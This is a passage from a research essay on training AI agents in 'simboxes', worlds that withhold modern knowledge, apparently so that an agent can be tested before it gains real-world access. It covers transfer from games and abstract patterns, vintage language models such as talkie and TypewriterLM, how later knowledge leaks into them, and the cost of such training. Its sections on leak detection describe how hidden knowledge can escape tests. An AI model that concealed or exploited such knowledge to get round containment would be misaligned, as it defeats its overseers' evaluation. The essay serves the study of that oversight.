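| Reinforcement learning | 49.4 | 55.0 | 82.6 |
| The same, without reasoning hints | 48.0 | 50.1 | 80.4 |
| The same, with random moves marked correct | 47.5 | 47.5 | 55.4 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the same game data | 38.0 | 32.1 | 71.5 |

In the random-moves control, rewarding the model for arbitrary answers achieved little, so the model had to learn something about Snake to benefit. The training prompts also included advice written by GPT-4o, another language model, such as to find the nearest apple by calculating Manhattan distances (squares across plus squares up or down). Without this advice, the gain in mathematics fell from 1.7 points to 0.3. Much of the gain may therefore have come from practising a mathematical way of thinking that the prompts described.

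The large gain on 3D scenes did not depend on the hints. It also wasn't specific to games, since the version trained on mathematics problems reached 79.3% on the same questions. Training probably made the model work through each question more carefully, using counting and addition it already knew, since Snake doesn't teach a model to count coloured blocks.

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained a model on three text games: tic-tac-toe, a simple negotiation game, and Kuhn Poker, which has a three-card deck. The model played both sides, so its opponent improved as it did. *SPIRAL* then tested it on eight benchmarks, six of them mainly mathematical. The average score of Qwen3-4B-Base, a base model that had learned to predict text but not yet to follow instructions, rose from 34.0% to 44.5%. Its score on one set of competition problems rose from 42.4% to 61.6%. Training on Kuhn Poker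 alone raised the average to 43.4%.

The gains depended on the opponent. Training against random moves did not help, and training against a fixed model, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, gave smaller gains. The trained model went from never beating Gemini to beating it 62.5% of the time, presumably in part by exploiting patterns in its play. Fine-tuning on 25,000 games played by a stronger model raised the benchmark average to only 39.7%.

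Liu and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to look for particular reasoning patterns in the model's games and mathematics solutions. By late in training, the model worked through separate cases in 72% of games and 71% of solutions. It calculated expected values in 78% of games but only 28% of solutions, which is reasonable, since most mathematics problems don't involve chance.

In one example, the model solves an equation with squares and powers of three by trying one case after another. Kuhn Poker could have encouraged it to list cases, but the game has no such equations, so the algebra must have come from pretraining. The differences between models fit this explanation. Three base models gained between 8.0 and 10.5 points. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already learned to follow instructions, gained 2.0, and a model that had already been trained heavily on reasoning gained 1.4.

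The results on games are similar. The trained 4B model won 59.5% of its games against Gemini 2.0 Flash, averaged over six games, including three it had not trained on. The untrained base model won 18.7%, but an instruction-following model with none of this game training won 57.6%. On Pig Dice, a game outside the training set, the base model won 0.2% and every game-trained version won at least 97%. A jump that large suggests the base model had mostly been failing to produce usable moves.

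Games can evidently improve how a pretrained model uses its existing knowledge. But neither project shows that games alone can produce mathematical ability. The same experiment would be hard to run on an agent that started with random weights, because it could not read the questions.

### From meaningless patterns to language

Researchers can get around that problem by first training a network on abstract patterns, then measuring how quickly it learns from text. This is the closest existing test of whether a network can acquire skill without facts. A program generates the patterns, so they contain no people, places or technology.

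Some of this work uses cellular automata, grids of cells in which every cell repeatedly changes according to the states of its neighbours. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos*, trained separate language models on different automata with a single row of cells. Models trained on more complex patterns did better at reasoning tasks and at predicting chess moves. Models trained on uniform or repetitive patterns did worse, as did many of those trained on very chaotic ones. Completely predictable or completely unpredictable worlds may likewise be poor places to train an agent.

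Lee and colleagues used a 12-by-12 grid with ten possible states per cell. A small network with random weights set the rule for each sequence, so their model had to infer a new rule each time instead of memorising one. It trained on 164 million tokens (the small units into which a model divides data). The researchers then discarded the parts of the model that represent individual tokens and trained the rest on ordinary text, mathematics or code. The model is therefore very unlikely to have carried over facts from the grids.

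In the main tests, models with this warm-up ended with about 4–6% lower perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. They were up to 1.6 times as fast to reach the final perplexity of a model without the warm-up. The warm-up even did better than a warm-up on ten times as much ordinary text. Gains on reasoning were mixed. On school mathematics problems, with 32 attempts at each, the success rate rose only from 36.6% to 37.9%.

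In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) first gave models a tiny amount of practice on simple procedures such as sorting symbols and removing duplicates. These models then needed only 55% as much ordinary text, 67% as much code or 86% as much mathematical data to match the prediction error of models without this practice. In tests on small models, shuffling the symbols within each practice sequence removed the benefit, which shows that their order was essential.

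Practice with formal logic may also help. *Logic Before Language* (Cheng, Aletras and Valentino, 2026) reports that this practice let models reach 80% accuracy on linguistic tasks with 36 billion fewer tokens than models starting from scratch needed.

### What carries over, and whether it is worth the cost

*Between Circuits and Chomsky* (2025) found that a warm-up on matching brackets made models better at judging whether sentences were grammatical, while a warm-up on ordinary text did not. Too much bracket practice was harmful. One possible explanation is that nested brackets prepare a network for the nested structure of sentences.

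Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, tested this on models with up to seven billion weights. A model with three billion weights scored 62.3% on a set of ten benchmarks after bracket practice and 63 billion tokens of text, while a model of the same size without that practice scored 62.0% after 84 billion tokens. The average gain shrank to 0.6 points at seven billion weights. Grammar did not improve consistently. The ability to find and reuse something from much earlier in a passage improved more reliably, and a model also needs that ability to match a closing bracket to its opening one.

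Small differences in the practice task can matter a great deal. In Shinnick, Saratchandran and colleagues' *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity* (2026), small models practised tracking a stack, a list from which the most recently added item leaves first, and later scored up to 3.9 points higher on questions that required linking several facts. Practice with a queue, from which the oldest item leaves first, did not help, and neither did practice with the stack after the model had learned from text. Removing duplicates was among the best tasks for Jiang and colleagues but lowered Yamaguchi and colleagues' benchmark average by 7.2 points. A training world may therefore be rich and still not prepare an agent for language.

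The benefits are also less reliable than the reported savings suggest. Riazhskykh, Luu and Bojar (2026), in *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining*, repeated the bracket experiments in six European languages. For their smallest models, they tested 48 combinations of language, bracket type and way of dividing text into tokens, running each three times. Only 20 combinations produced a gain in all three runs, and seven of these were in English.

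Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) offer the most serious challenge in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*. They reproduced one of Lee and colleagues' experiments and got a 5.4% improvement in perplexity from training on automata first. But when they started the model's token representations from smaller random numbers, the fresh model improved by 9.0% and the automata's advantage vanished. They also found that, for the same total compute, spending part of it on abstract patterns never gave better predictions than spending all of it on text, even when that meant rereading the same 100 million tokens.

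This is strong evidence against the method as a way to save money, at least for models of the size tested, which was under a billion weights. It is weaker evidence against transfer itself. Adding abstract practice to a fixed amount of text still helped at 50 and 100 million tokens, even with the better starting weights, but the benefit was gone by one billion. Stern and colleagues chose the smaller amounts partly because they resemble how much language a person may learn from. A simbox would also have little text, so it falls in the range where the practice seems most useful.

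Still, finding an earlier item and keeping track of a list are a long way from general intelligence. All the models also later trained on ordinary text, most of it modern. The abstract patterns gave them a head start in learning language but did not replace that text.

### The distances crossed without imported knowledge

Learning systems that started without human recordings or pretrained weights have transferred skills to new tasks from the same generator, and from a simulator to a physical hand. Networks trained on meaningless patterns have transferred a little skill to language. The evidence for transfer between substantially different games, and from games to mathematics, comes almost entirely from systems that already had imported knowledge. Researchers have mostly studied transfer in pretrained models because those models are much more useful, so this evidence does not show that imported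 knowledge is necessary.

A more direct test would train an agent from random weights in a rich low-technology world, then teach it to read and calculate its speed-up over a fresh network. The agent's experience would have to help with more than finding earlier items in a sequence, and the comparison would need well-chosen starting weights for both. The test would also need a large body of text that did not immediately supply the withheld knowledge. Books written before computers existed are an obvious candidate, and researchers have already trained language models on them. (A later section covers an attempt to teach one of these models to write code.)

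## Language models trained only on old text

A vintage language model is trained only on text written before a chosen date, called its knowledge cutoff. Most people who build such models want to study history, or to test forecasts with a model whose training text predates the outcome. Though built for other purposes, these models are the closest working example of the simbox proposal, because they have a fair amount of general ability and their training text ends well before the present.

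That education is very different from an agent's life in a village. A language model learns by predicting text, so it never acts in 1913 or faces the consequences of a mistake there. It starts with a whole civilisation's written knowledge, whereas Cannell's agents would have to find most things out for themselves. That knowledge also doesn't come from one time and place. The best-known vintage model's texts end in 1930, as Digital Humanities Now notes in *Are “Vintage LLMs” the start of a new humanistic field?* (2026), and many of them are much older.

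A cutoff also removes the three kinds of withheld knowledge unevenly. A 1930 cutoff removes nearly everything about present-day people and institutions, along with nuclear weapons and genetic engineering. It leaves in high explosives and the poison gases of the First World War, which journals and patents of the time describe. It excludes Turing's 1936 paper but keeps discussions of Charles Babbage's plans for a programmable machine, which date back to the 1840s, and the word "robot", which reached English in the 1920s. A designer who wanted to remove this remaining material would have to filter by subject as well as date.

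### talkie and its modern twin

The best-known vintage model is talkie, which Levine, Duvenaud and Radford describe in *Introducing talkie* (2026). It has 13 billion weights and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and court decisions. The cutoff is 1931 because American works published through 1930 are out of copyright, not for safety reasons.

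To measure how training on old text affects performance, the team trained a second model on modern web pages, using the same architecture and the same amount of computation. On average, talkie scored lower than the modern model. It did about as well on core tests of language understanding and numeracy, but worse on tests of knowledge. Many of the knowledge questions were unfair because nobody could have answered them in 1930, and removing them roughly halved the gap.

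Levine and colleagues suspect that scanning errors and a different mix of subjects explain much of what remains. Nothing was published digitally in 1930, so every page had to be transcribed by software, which often misreads old print. In one scan of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, "lovely emerald green" became "l^^ely e^merald ^reen". They measured the effect of these errors by training models on different transcriptions of the same texts. With the same amount of computation, training on conventional software's transcriptions gave only 30% of the performance of training on human ones. A simple automatic clean-up raised this to about 70%.

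That part of the loss comes from using text printed on old paper, and a designer who commissioned new text for a simbox would avoid it. The mix of subjects is harder to discount. According to talkie-lm, the project's GitHub page, the twins' training texts differ a good deal in subject matter as well as date, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the missing decades.

Even so, the twins support premise 2 in a way that the XLand and Minecraft agents could not, because reading and arithmetic are much closer to what people want from a general agent. They show that a model can acquire both without the facts of the last 90 years or so. Whether it could also do without the science and mathematics from before 1930 is a different question, and a medieval village would have very little of either. (Later sections take up talkie's attempts at Python and *talkie-1930-coder*, a version fine-tuned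 for software work.)

The talkie team hoped to release a larger model in the summer of 2026, about as capable as OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3. That September, *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) still listed talkie, with 13 billion weights, among the largest models trained only on old text.

### An earlier cutoff and a smaller library

Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, set their cutoff at the last year before the First World War and had much less text to train on. They collected 54 billion tokens written between 1700 and 1913, almost 98% of them from books in Harvard's library. They trained their model, TypewriterLM, which has 7.2 billion weights, on about 2.6 passes through this collection.

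They compared it with other vintage models and two modern ones on multiple-choice tests. ARC has an easier and a harder set of school science questions. In HellaSwag, the model chooses which continuation of an everyday scene makes sense. Guessing would score about 25%.

| Model | Latest text | Weights (billions) | ARC, easier (%) | ARC, harder (%) | HellaSwag (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 1.2 | 30.3 | 22.0 | 25.9 |
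| Mr. Chatterbox | 1899 | 0.3 | 33.9 | 22.9 | 28.2 |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 | 36.7 | 23.9 | 32.3 |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 | 43.3 | 27.9 | 36.1 |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 | 55.8 | 35.6 | 49.8 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.6 | 50.8 | 28.2 | 48.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 | 77.4 | 51.6 | 65.9 |

The vintage models with later cutoffs also tend to be larger, so the table can't show how much of the improvement comes from later knowledge. The modern models look far more efficient. GPT-2 XL has about a fifth as many weights as TypewriterLM, yet it scores higher on the easier science questions and on HellaSwag.

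Part of TypewriterLM's gap with GPT-2 XL on HellaSwag came from dialect. Luo and colleagues first kept only the questions about fairly timeless activities, such as cooking and fishing, which barely changed the scores. Then they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite 2,048 of these in the prose of around 1800, so that "baking cookies" might become "baking biscuits at the hearth". TypewriterLM rose from 36.2% to 40.0% and GPT-2 XL fell from 48.2% to 41.2%, narrowing the gap from 12 points to about one. On the same rewritten questions, talkie scored 52.3%, less than two points behind Qwen3-4B.

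A modern model's version of old prose may have made some questions harder for every test-taker. But the result is a warning for anyone measuring an agent from a restricted world, because a test in our language, with our examples, partly measures how much the agent resembles us. The problem would be worse for judges examining an agent from an invented village.

Ranke-4B is a family of models by economic historians, among them Göttlich, Loibner and Voth, who write about the field in *History LLMs*. According to Luo and colleagues, it was trained on 80 billion tokens and has versions with cutoffs between 1913 and 1946. A simbox designer could compare neighbouring versions to see what a few more years of text add. The choice of cutoff matters a great deal, because by the end of 1946 newspapers had reported both the atomic bomb and the electronic computer ENIAC.

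### Questions from the period itself

If vintage models do badly partly because the tests are modern, they should do better on tests made from old books. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) has 866 questions based on 187 texts from 1831 to 1930. One question is how the Indian historian Baman Das Basu would have described, in 1922, the British politician Thomas Macaulay's importance to Western education in India. The right answer, from Basu's book, is that the credit belongs to Indians, who had set up a college long before Macaulay wrote on the subject. A wrong answer, from a British government report of 1882, is that it belongs to Macaulay.

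In the first version of the test, the researchers check whether a model assigns a higher probability to the authentic answer than to the wrong ones, without having it write anything. On this version, talkie scored higher than its modern twin, with 39.5% against 18.2% on filling in missing text and 44.0% against 34.1% on knowledge and inference. It also had the best overall score of the models they tested, which takes the models' confidence into account as well, but its lead was small (0.157 against 0.163, where lower is better). Modern models often assigned a higher probability to a wrong answer because it sounded modern.

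When the models had to write their own answers, talkie did much worse. Its instruction-tuned version scored 22.6% on knowledge and inference, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 96.1%. Missing modern facts can't explain this, because answering the questions requires only what people knew at the time. The result also can't show how much the restriction to old text affected talkie's score, because GPT-6 Astra had vastly more training of every kind and the twin was not tested this way. Underwood and colleagues think talkie handles complicated questions poorly because of its instruction training.

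GPT-6 Astra also imitated old writing better than talkie did. A separate model that estimates when a text was written dated GPT-6 Astra's answers to within four years of the intended date on average, compared with about 13 years for talkie's. A model with modern knowledge can therefore imitate a person from the past more convincingly than one trained only on old text. This helps designers who need realistic villagers, but it also means that judges can't infer from a convincing performance that a model lacks modern knowledge.

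### How later knowledge gets in

Later text can leak into the training data when an item is misdated. Luo and colleagues filtered Harvard's collection by each item's main catalogue date, which for a journal or an annual report can be the year the series began, so later volumes passed the filter. TypewriterLM could generate the fact that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918, which the team traced to a series on American mineral resources that began in 1882. An earlier version of the model described the Civil Rights Act of 1964, probably because the training data included a congressional journal published since 1789.

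Some text collections have no dates. *Lüshi-1840* (Liu, 2026) describes building a model of classical Chinese with an intended cutoff of 1840. The first attempt dated many books by the first dynasty named in their opening lines. This put the collected works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, in the sixth century, because his surname is also the name of a dynasty. When Liu gave the resulting model a list of emperors' reign names up to the one current in 1840, its top prediction was the first character of the next reign name, from 1851, a sign that it had learned from later text. For the second attempt, Liu had a language model date thousands of books from their titles and opening lines, and added rules to catch its mistakes. The same character then ranked 203rd among the new model's predictions.

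An old book can also contain newer pages, such as a preface or an editor's footnotes. In Liu's cleaned collection, one medical classic still had 2,741 notes by its 1924 editor. Libraries add ownership stamps and catalogue numbers, and scanning companies add notices. Luo and colleagues mention a model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875 that still produces the phrase "Digitized by Google". Though harmless, the phrase refers to a present-day institution and to digital text, both of which a simbox is supposed to withhold.

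Modern AI models transcribe old print more accurately than conventional software, but Levine and colleagues found that the models tend to insert modern facts into the text. The team is therefore building its own transcription system. A model's list of tokens can also contain modern vocabulary, so Luo and colleagues made a new list from their old books.

The talkie team used a classifier to search documents for anachronistic sequences of words, but it missed some leaks. When asked who was president of the United States in 1936, talkie named Franklin Roosevelt, gave his term as 1933 to 1937 and listed three New Deal laws. Several details were wrong, but the correct ones could not have come from anything published by 1930. Levine and colleagues attribute this knowledge to an earlier version with seven billion weights, and say that the 13-billion-weight version also has some knowledge of the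 Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

Most of this wouldn't help anyone build a weapon. It does show that a team can aim mainly to keep later text out, know most of the ways it gets in, and still let in information about some of the most heavily documented events of the century. A rarely mentioned fact would probably be easier to keep out, but also harder to notice if it got in.

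### Measuring a cutoff by surprise

One test of a cutoff measures how improbable a model finds descriptions of dated events. Luo and colleagues took 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025 from Wikipedia's timelines and calculated bits per byte for each:

bits per byte = NLL / (ln 2 × number of bytes)

The negative log-likelihood (NLL) of a text is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to it, so less probable text has a higher NLL. Dividing the NLL by ln 2 converts it to bits, and dividing by the text's length in bytes makes long and short descriptions comparable.

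Suppose a description and its year take up 80 bytes, about 80 letters and spaces, and the NLL is 68.5. The result is 68.5 / (0.693 × 80), or about 1.24, which is TypewriterLM's average for events up to its cutoff. Its average for later events is 1.60, which means an NLL of about 89 at the same length. The average for events after the cutoff is 30% higher for TypewriterLM and 41% higher for talkie. The average for Llama-3.1-8B, a modern model that was probably trained on text about almost all of these events, stays roughly level across the three centuries.

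The rise is good evidence that a model was trained on little text from the later period, but only weak evidence that it was trained on none. An average over hundreds of events hardly changes if the model has learned about one of them. TypewriterLM's average rose as expected even though the model had learned about Czechoslovakia.

Liu's experiments help to show what affects the test's results. Liu tested models on Chinese court annals compiled after the cutoff and divided each model's score by a modern model's. For the full-sized model, this ratio was 1.38 times as high for events after 1840 as for events up to 1820. For a smaller model trained on the same collection, the figure was 1.33. It fell to 1.16 for a second smaller model, whose training text also included later court records and other books and was only 2.7% longer. The two smaller models had almost the same results for events before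 the 1820s, when the added records begin, and different results from then on.

So the test can detect a modest amount of text if that text covers the events being tested, but it can miss scattered contamination. Liu's first, badly dated collection mentioned one late reign name more than 2,600 times, and only the list of emperors exposed it. Liu found the material still left in the cleaned collection by searching the books themselves, and none of the tests on the model would have revealed it. Models without an 1840 cutoff that had trained mainly on older texts also assigned lower probability to the later annals, so a rising curve doesn't establish a cutoff date.

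### Asking what the model remembers

In the second, more direct test, Luo and colleagues described 1,744 of the events to each model and asked what had happened and in what year. Under the strict rule, an answer counted only if it gave the right year and some correct detail that wasn't in the question. The relaxed rule required only the detail. A correct answer shows knowledge if the event came before the cutoff, but suggests a leak if it came later.

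| Model | Correct before cutoff, strict (%) | Correct before cutoff, relaxed (%) | Correct after cutoff, strict (%) | Correct after cutoff, relaxed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie, instruction-tuned | 34.5 | 53.3 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| TypewriterLM, instruction-tuned on the larger set | 6.2 | 20.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

TimeCapsuleLLM showed the least knowledge of later events, but this is not evidence that excluding later text worked. Of the 394 events that its training text could have covered, the model recalled none under the strict rule and only about two under the relaxed one. It would probably have recalled almost none of the later events even if its training text had included every newspaper since 1875.

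If a model remembers some of what it read, its score on later events can be roughly corrected for what it forgot. If a share L of the later events leaked into training, and the model recalls a share R of the events it has read about, it should answer about L × R of the later questions correctly. TypewriterLM's 0.1% is one event out of 1,168. With R at 6.2%, about 16 leaked events would typically produce one correct answer. The true number could be larger, because a leaked event probably appears in only one or two stray volumes, and the model is less likely to remember it than an event discussed in hundreds of books.

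Recall also depends on how well a model has learned to answer questions. Talkie met the strict standard on 2.9% of the earlier events before instruction training and 34.5% afterwards. Some of the gain may come from the encyclopedias used in that training, but the model probably contained most of the knowledge already. Leaked knowledge of later events could stay hidden in the same way until someone found the right way to ask. Even the tuned version scored 0.0% on later events under the strict standard, although its makers had already found that it contained information about the Second World War.

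*Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) used a narrower version of the test on models with cutoffs in each year from 1999 to 2024. Each model was given three American presidents in order and asked for the next. The models were right in 67 of the 83 cases that fell before their cutoffs and in none of the later ones. These models knew a good deal about their own period, which makes their failures more meaningful. But several models answered Bill Gates for 2020, and the test covered only six elections.

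A designer could check such a test by planting a few harmless later facts in the training text, some often and some only once, and counting how many the test detects. If it misses most of them, the designer can't rely on it to rule out other later facts in the text.

### Learning to answer without modern examples

Developers usually teach a base model to answer questions by fine-tuning it on examples of helpful answers. Those examples come from modern people or modern AI models, so using them would undo some of the restriction to old text.

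He and colleagues used modern examples but filtered them with GPT-4.1, which checked each conversation for anything that people couldn't have known, or wouldn't have cared about, before 2000. They kept only the roughly 425,000 examples in which GPT-4.1 found nothing and rated its confidence 10 out of 10. The version with the 1999 cutoff then won 12.6% of comparisons with a small modern chat model, and the 2024 version won 16.8%, so twenty-five years of missing knowledge accounted for about four points. The rest of the deficit probably comes mostly from the amount of training text, since the modern model was trained on about 31 times as much.

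The talkie team started with old books that already had a question-and-answer structure, such as etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias. This wasn't enough, so the team then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge talkie's answers and trained talkie to favour the ones it preferred. The judge's average rating for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. Each preference can pass on only a little about modern taste, but training uses many of them, and the seven-billion-weight version was writing in listicles by the end of it. Finally, the team trained talkie on conversations between itself and Claude Opus 4.6. The team hopes to use vintage models as judges in future.

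Luo and colleagues have the strictest method. Every answer in their training examples comes from a passage in an old book and may use only words from that passage, plus a short list of function words such as "the" and "this". A program discards answers that use other words, after allowing for scanning errors and small changes such as word endings. For example, if a passage says that the whale breathes with lungs, an answer may repeat this but may not call the whale a mammal unless the passage uses that word.

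Modern models still play a part. Claude Opus wrote the questions for the first 1,000 answers, and people checked them. The team then fine-tuned TypewriterLM on those examples to write questions itself. A modern model helped choose the best question-answer pairs, leaving 287,860. The rule also can't help if the passage itself is a leak, but it does stop a modern model from adding its own knowledge to the answers, where most of that knowledge would otherwise enter.

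This restriction means the examples can't show much reasoning. Numbers must also appear in the passage, so an answer can't add 17 and 25 unless the passage contains 42. Nor can an answer combine two books or explain an old idea in plainer words. On 376 prompts that a person could have answered before 1913, the version trained on the large set won 42.0% of comparisons with GPT-1900, and a version trained on about 1,000 examples won 46.5%. GPT-1900 has less than half as many weights and scores lower in science, but it was trained on answers that modern models wrote freely. The models also differ in other ways, so the comparison gives only a rough idea of how much the restriction weakens the answers. On a separate test of following precise instructions, neither version differed significantly from GPT-1900, and the one trained on the large set came close to talkie's score.

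In a simbox, the rule would suit the early stages of teaching an agent to read and reply, but it would be a poor way to teach science, where the right answer often isn't in the book.

### The supply of old text

The amount of old text is fixed. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. Better transcription would get more out of the same pages, and adding other languages would help. But some of those languages have very little text. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a project that trains Polish models on text from before 1918, has 3.1 billion words, and Liu's collection covering all of classical Chinese has about 1.3 billion characters.

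An earlier cutoff makes the shortage worse. Moving it from 1930 to 1800 would remove text about dynamite, poison gas and Babbage's machine, but also most of the books. A designer who wants both a world as primitive as Cannell's village and an agent more capable than the first ChatGPT would therefore have to get most of the training data from other sources.

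## Starting from experience alone, and what it costs

If old books don't provide enough training data, an agent in a restricted world has to get the rest from its own experience there. Cannell thinks this would add very little to the cost of building AGI. His critic in the comments thought it could take as much computation as simulating a civilisation.

### One extra training run

Cannell observes that an AGI design costs the same to run inside a simbox as outside it, because only the data differ. If a laboratory needs N training runs to perfect a design, it can do them all in simboxes and then train the finished design once more with access to the real world, for a total of N + 1 runs instead of N.

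He estimated that the extra run would take at most about 10²⁵ operations, assuming a model the size of a human brain that performs 10¹⁶ operations a second for 10⁹ seconds, or about 30 years. In 2022 he estimated that this would take 300 processor-years and cost less than $10 million. That figure is optimistic because it assumes every processor works near its theoretical maximum, but even three times as much would be cheap for an AI company. He thought the world would cost little compared with the agent, because role-playing games already have detailed historical and fantasy settings that are consistent apart from an occasional anachronistic joke.

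The critic objected that a simbox can't use the internet, the existing human writing that lets language models train quickly. The simulation would have to recreate the whole process that produced that writing. At best this would mean running many agents for simulated years, and it would take far longer if they learned as slowly as current systems. A laboratory could do this once and share the results among all its designs. But the critic expected that it would also have to vary the data, since how an agent turns out depends partly on the data it learns from.

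Cannell answered that there was no dataset to rebuild, since the agents would learn from their own lives, as people did before the internet. He expected an AGI to need about 20 years of experience, and cited VPT as a system that had reached expert level in Minecraft after the equivalent of ten years. His comparison overstates VPT's skill and omits the roughly 22 years of practice that followed its training on videos. Those videos came from players who already knew the game, which also supports the critic's case.

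Time may be a bigger problem than money. Cannell expects the first AGI to think at roughly human speed, and would save time by having 100 to 1,000 copies learn in parallel. With 100 copies, 30 years of experience takes about 116 days, so ten experiments in a row would take just over three years. With 1,000 copies, each experiment takes less than 12 days, but no copy lives longer than that. Even with a shared memory, no copy would have kept a promise for a year or watched a friendship go wrong, and a test of altruism probably needs some experience of this kind.

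### How many lives it takes to fill a library

The critic's worry can be turned into a rough estimate by counting how many simulated people it would take to produce an agent's language data. The estimate rests on these assumptions:

1. Each inhabitant costs 10²⁵ operations and $10 million for 30 years. These are Cannell's figures, but he gave them for the agent in training, not its neighbours.
2. An inhabitant says or writes 15,000 words a day, or about 160 million in 30 years. This is a guess.
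3. A person hears and reads 30,000 words a day, or about 330 million by the age of 30. This is also a guess.
4. A language model needs about 200 billion words. This is roughly the size of talkie's training text, at three-quarters of a word per token.

| How the agent learns | Words needed | Lifetimes, if every word is useful | Cost, if every word is useful | Cost, if one word in 100 is useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
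| As efficiently as a person | 330 million | 2 | $20 million | $2 billion |
| As inefficiently as a language model | 200 billion | 1,200 | $12 billion | $1.2 trillion |

The dispute is therefore mostly about how efficiently the agent learns. Cannell is roughly right, even with the cost of the neighbours included, if the agent needs no more language than a child does, but the critic is right if it needs as much as talkie. Present systems are closer to the critic's case. XLand's final agents each needed about 850 years of play and learned no language. At Cannell's price, training a brain-sized agent for that long would cost about $280 million.

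Assumption 1 is probably the most questionable, because a villager doesn't need a brain-sized network to make conversation. A pretrained language model could write the whole library instead. With 100 billion weights and two operations per weight for each token, it would need about 5 × 10²² operations to write 260 billion tokens, which would cost roughly $50,000 at Cannell's price, though someone would have to check its writing for leakage. Most of the money in the table would therefore be spent on avoiding text by modern people and models.

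### Why the field turned to text

Cannell also used N + 1 to compare a simbox only with another programme that trains its agents in simulation. He called this DeepMind's path, from Atari games to Minecraft and beyond, and thought it led to AGI. Most laboratories have since built their best systems on language models.

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025), two leading reinforcement learning researchers, explain why researchers largely gave up on learning from experience. Reinforcement learning had produced programs that matched or beat people at Go, chess and StarCraft II, but those were closed problems with a single, precisely defined reward, and the agents never progressed to open-ended problems in the real world. Models trained on human text were much more general because the text contains examples of an enormous variety of tasks.

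Silver and Sutton think that, as a result, the field lost agents' ability to discover knowledge for themselves. They argue that imitation alone is unlikely to take a system beyond human ability in many important areas, and that the supply of good human data is running out. Experience doesn't run out in the same way, because a stronger agent generates more useful experience. Their example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for mathematics, which started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and then generated 100 million more by working with a program that checks proofs. Because it started with human proofs, AlphaProof is not an example of starting from experience alone.

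In a thought experiment from the essay, an agent trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might explain a physical problem by spirits, while one trained on the thought of 300 years ago would use Newton's mechanics. Moving from spirits to mechanics took experiments on the real world. An agent in a simbox can experiment only on invented physics, so it would correct its mistakes about its own world but learn little about ours. Cannell would welcome that result, but it would defeat Silver and Sutton's purpose.

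They mostly have real-world experience in mind. Their agents would operate computers, telescopes and laboratory robots for months or years, with rewards based on measurements such as a user's heart rate or exam results. They admit that this gives people fewer chances to intervene, and that such agents may be harder to interpret. They also see a safety benefit in the slowness of the physical world, since a drug trial takes time however clever its designer is. Training in a simulator would weaken that safeguard, because a simulation can run as fast as the hardware allows.

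### Ineffable Intelligence

In January 2026 Silver left Google DeepMind for his own London company, Ineffable Intelligence, which aims to use no human data. *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, written by Huang and Lin for Sequoia Capital, one of the company's main investors, describes the plan. Under the plan, the agent gets no pretraining and has nobody to imitate. It learns everything from basic movements to scientific discoveries by acting "in a world built to teach it". No other project with comparable funding comes as close to testing whether general competence can develop without modern text.

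The precedent Huang and Lin offer is Go. AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, had learned partly from human games. Its successor AlphaGo Zero learned only by playing itself, and its Elo rating (a measure of playing strength) rose from about 3,700 to more than 5,000. On the Elo scale, a player who is d points weaker should score

1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

of the available points. With d = 1,300, that is about one game in 1,800. DeepMind also redesigned the network and the search, so dropping the human games can't explain the whole gain. And a Go program practises on the real game, whereas nobody has an exact simulator of a hospital or a parliament. AlphaProof had the same advantage, since a proof that passes the checker is a real proof.

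In April the company raised $1.1 billion in seed funding, a start-up's first major investment, at a valuation of $5.1 billion. Tech.eu's *Ineffable Intelligence launches with record-breaking $1.1B Seed round* (2026) reports that this was Europe's largest seed round ever. The investors included Nvidia, Google and a British government fund, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ineffable Intelligence raises $1.1B at $5.1B valuation to build an AI ‘superlearner’* (2026). At Cannell's price, $1.1 billion would pay for 110 of his training runs, or about four runs if each agent needed as much experience as XLand's did.

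*Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company hired six people in September whom it calls cofounders. Four are former DeepMind colleagues of Silver's, and three of those worked with him on AlphaStar, the system that mastered StarCraft II. When the company chose Google Cloud to supply its computing power in June, *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026) described it as having no product. It doesn't appear to have published any research results either. For now, the company shows that experienced researchers and investors take the idea seriously, which counts in the idea's favor, but it adds no evidence that the idea works.

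Its stated aim is discovery, not the withholding of knowledge. Silver wants a system that "self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge", according to a source quoted in Kahn's *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves* (2026). The British fund Sovereign AI (2026) likewise says it invested in agents that discover new knowledge for themselves. Silver objects that human text limits what an agent can achieve, whereas Cannell objects that the agent learns too much from it.

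This difference affects how to interpret any future success. Huang and Lin hope that the agent will rediscover language, science and technology, work out the laws of physics, and design new kinds of computer. That would be excellent evidence that general ability doesn't depend on modern text, but it would also be a bad sign for the simbox, because an agent that can reinvent the computer has acquired something a simbox designer leaves out.

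### A world bigger than its simulator

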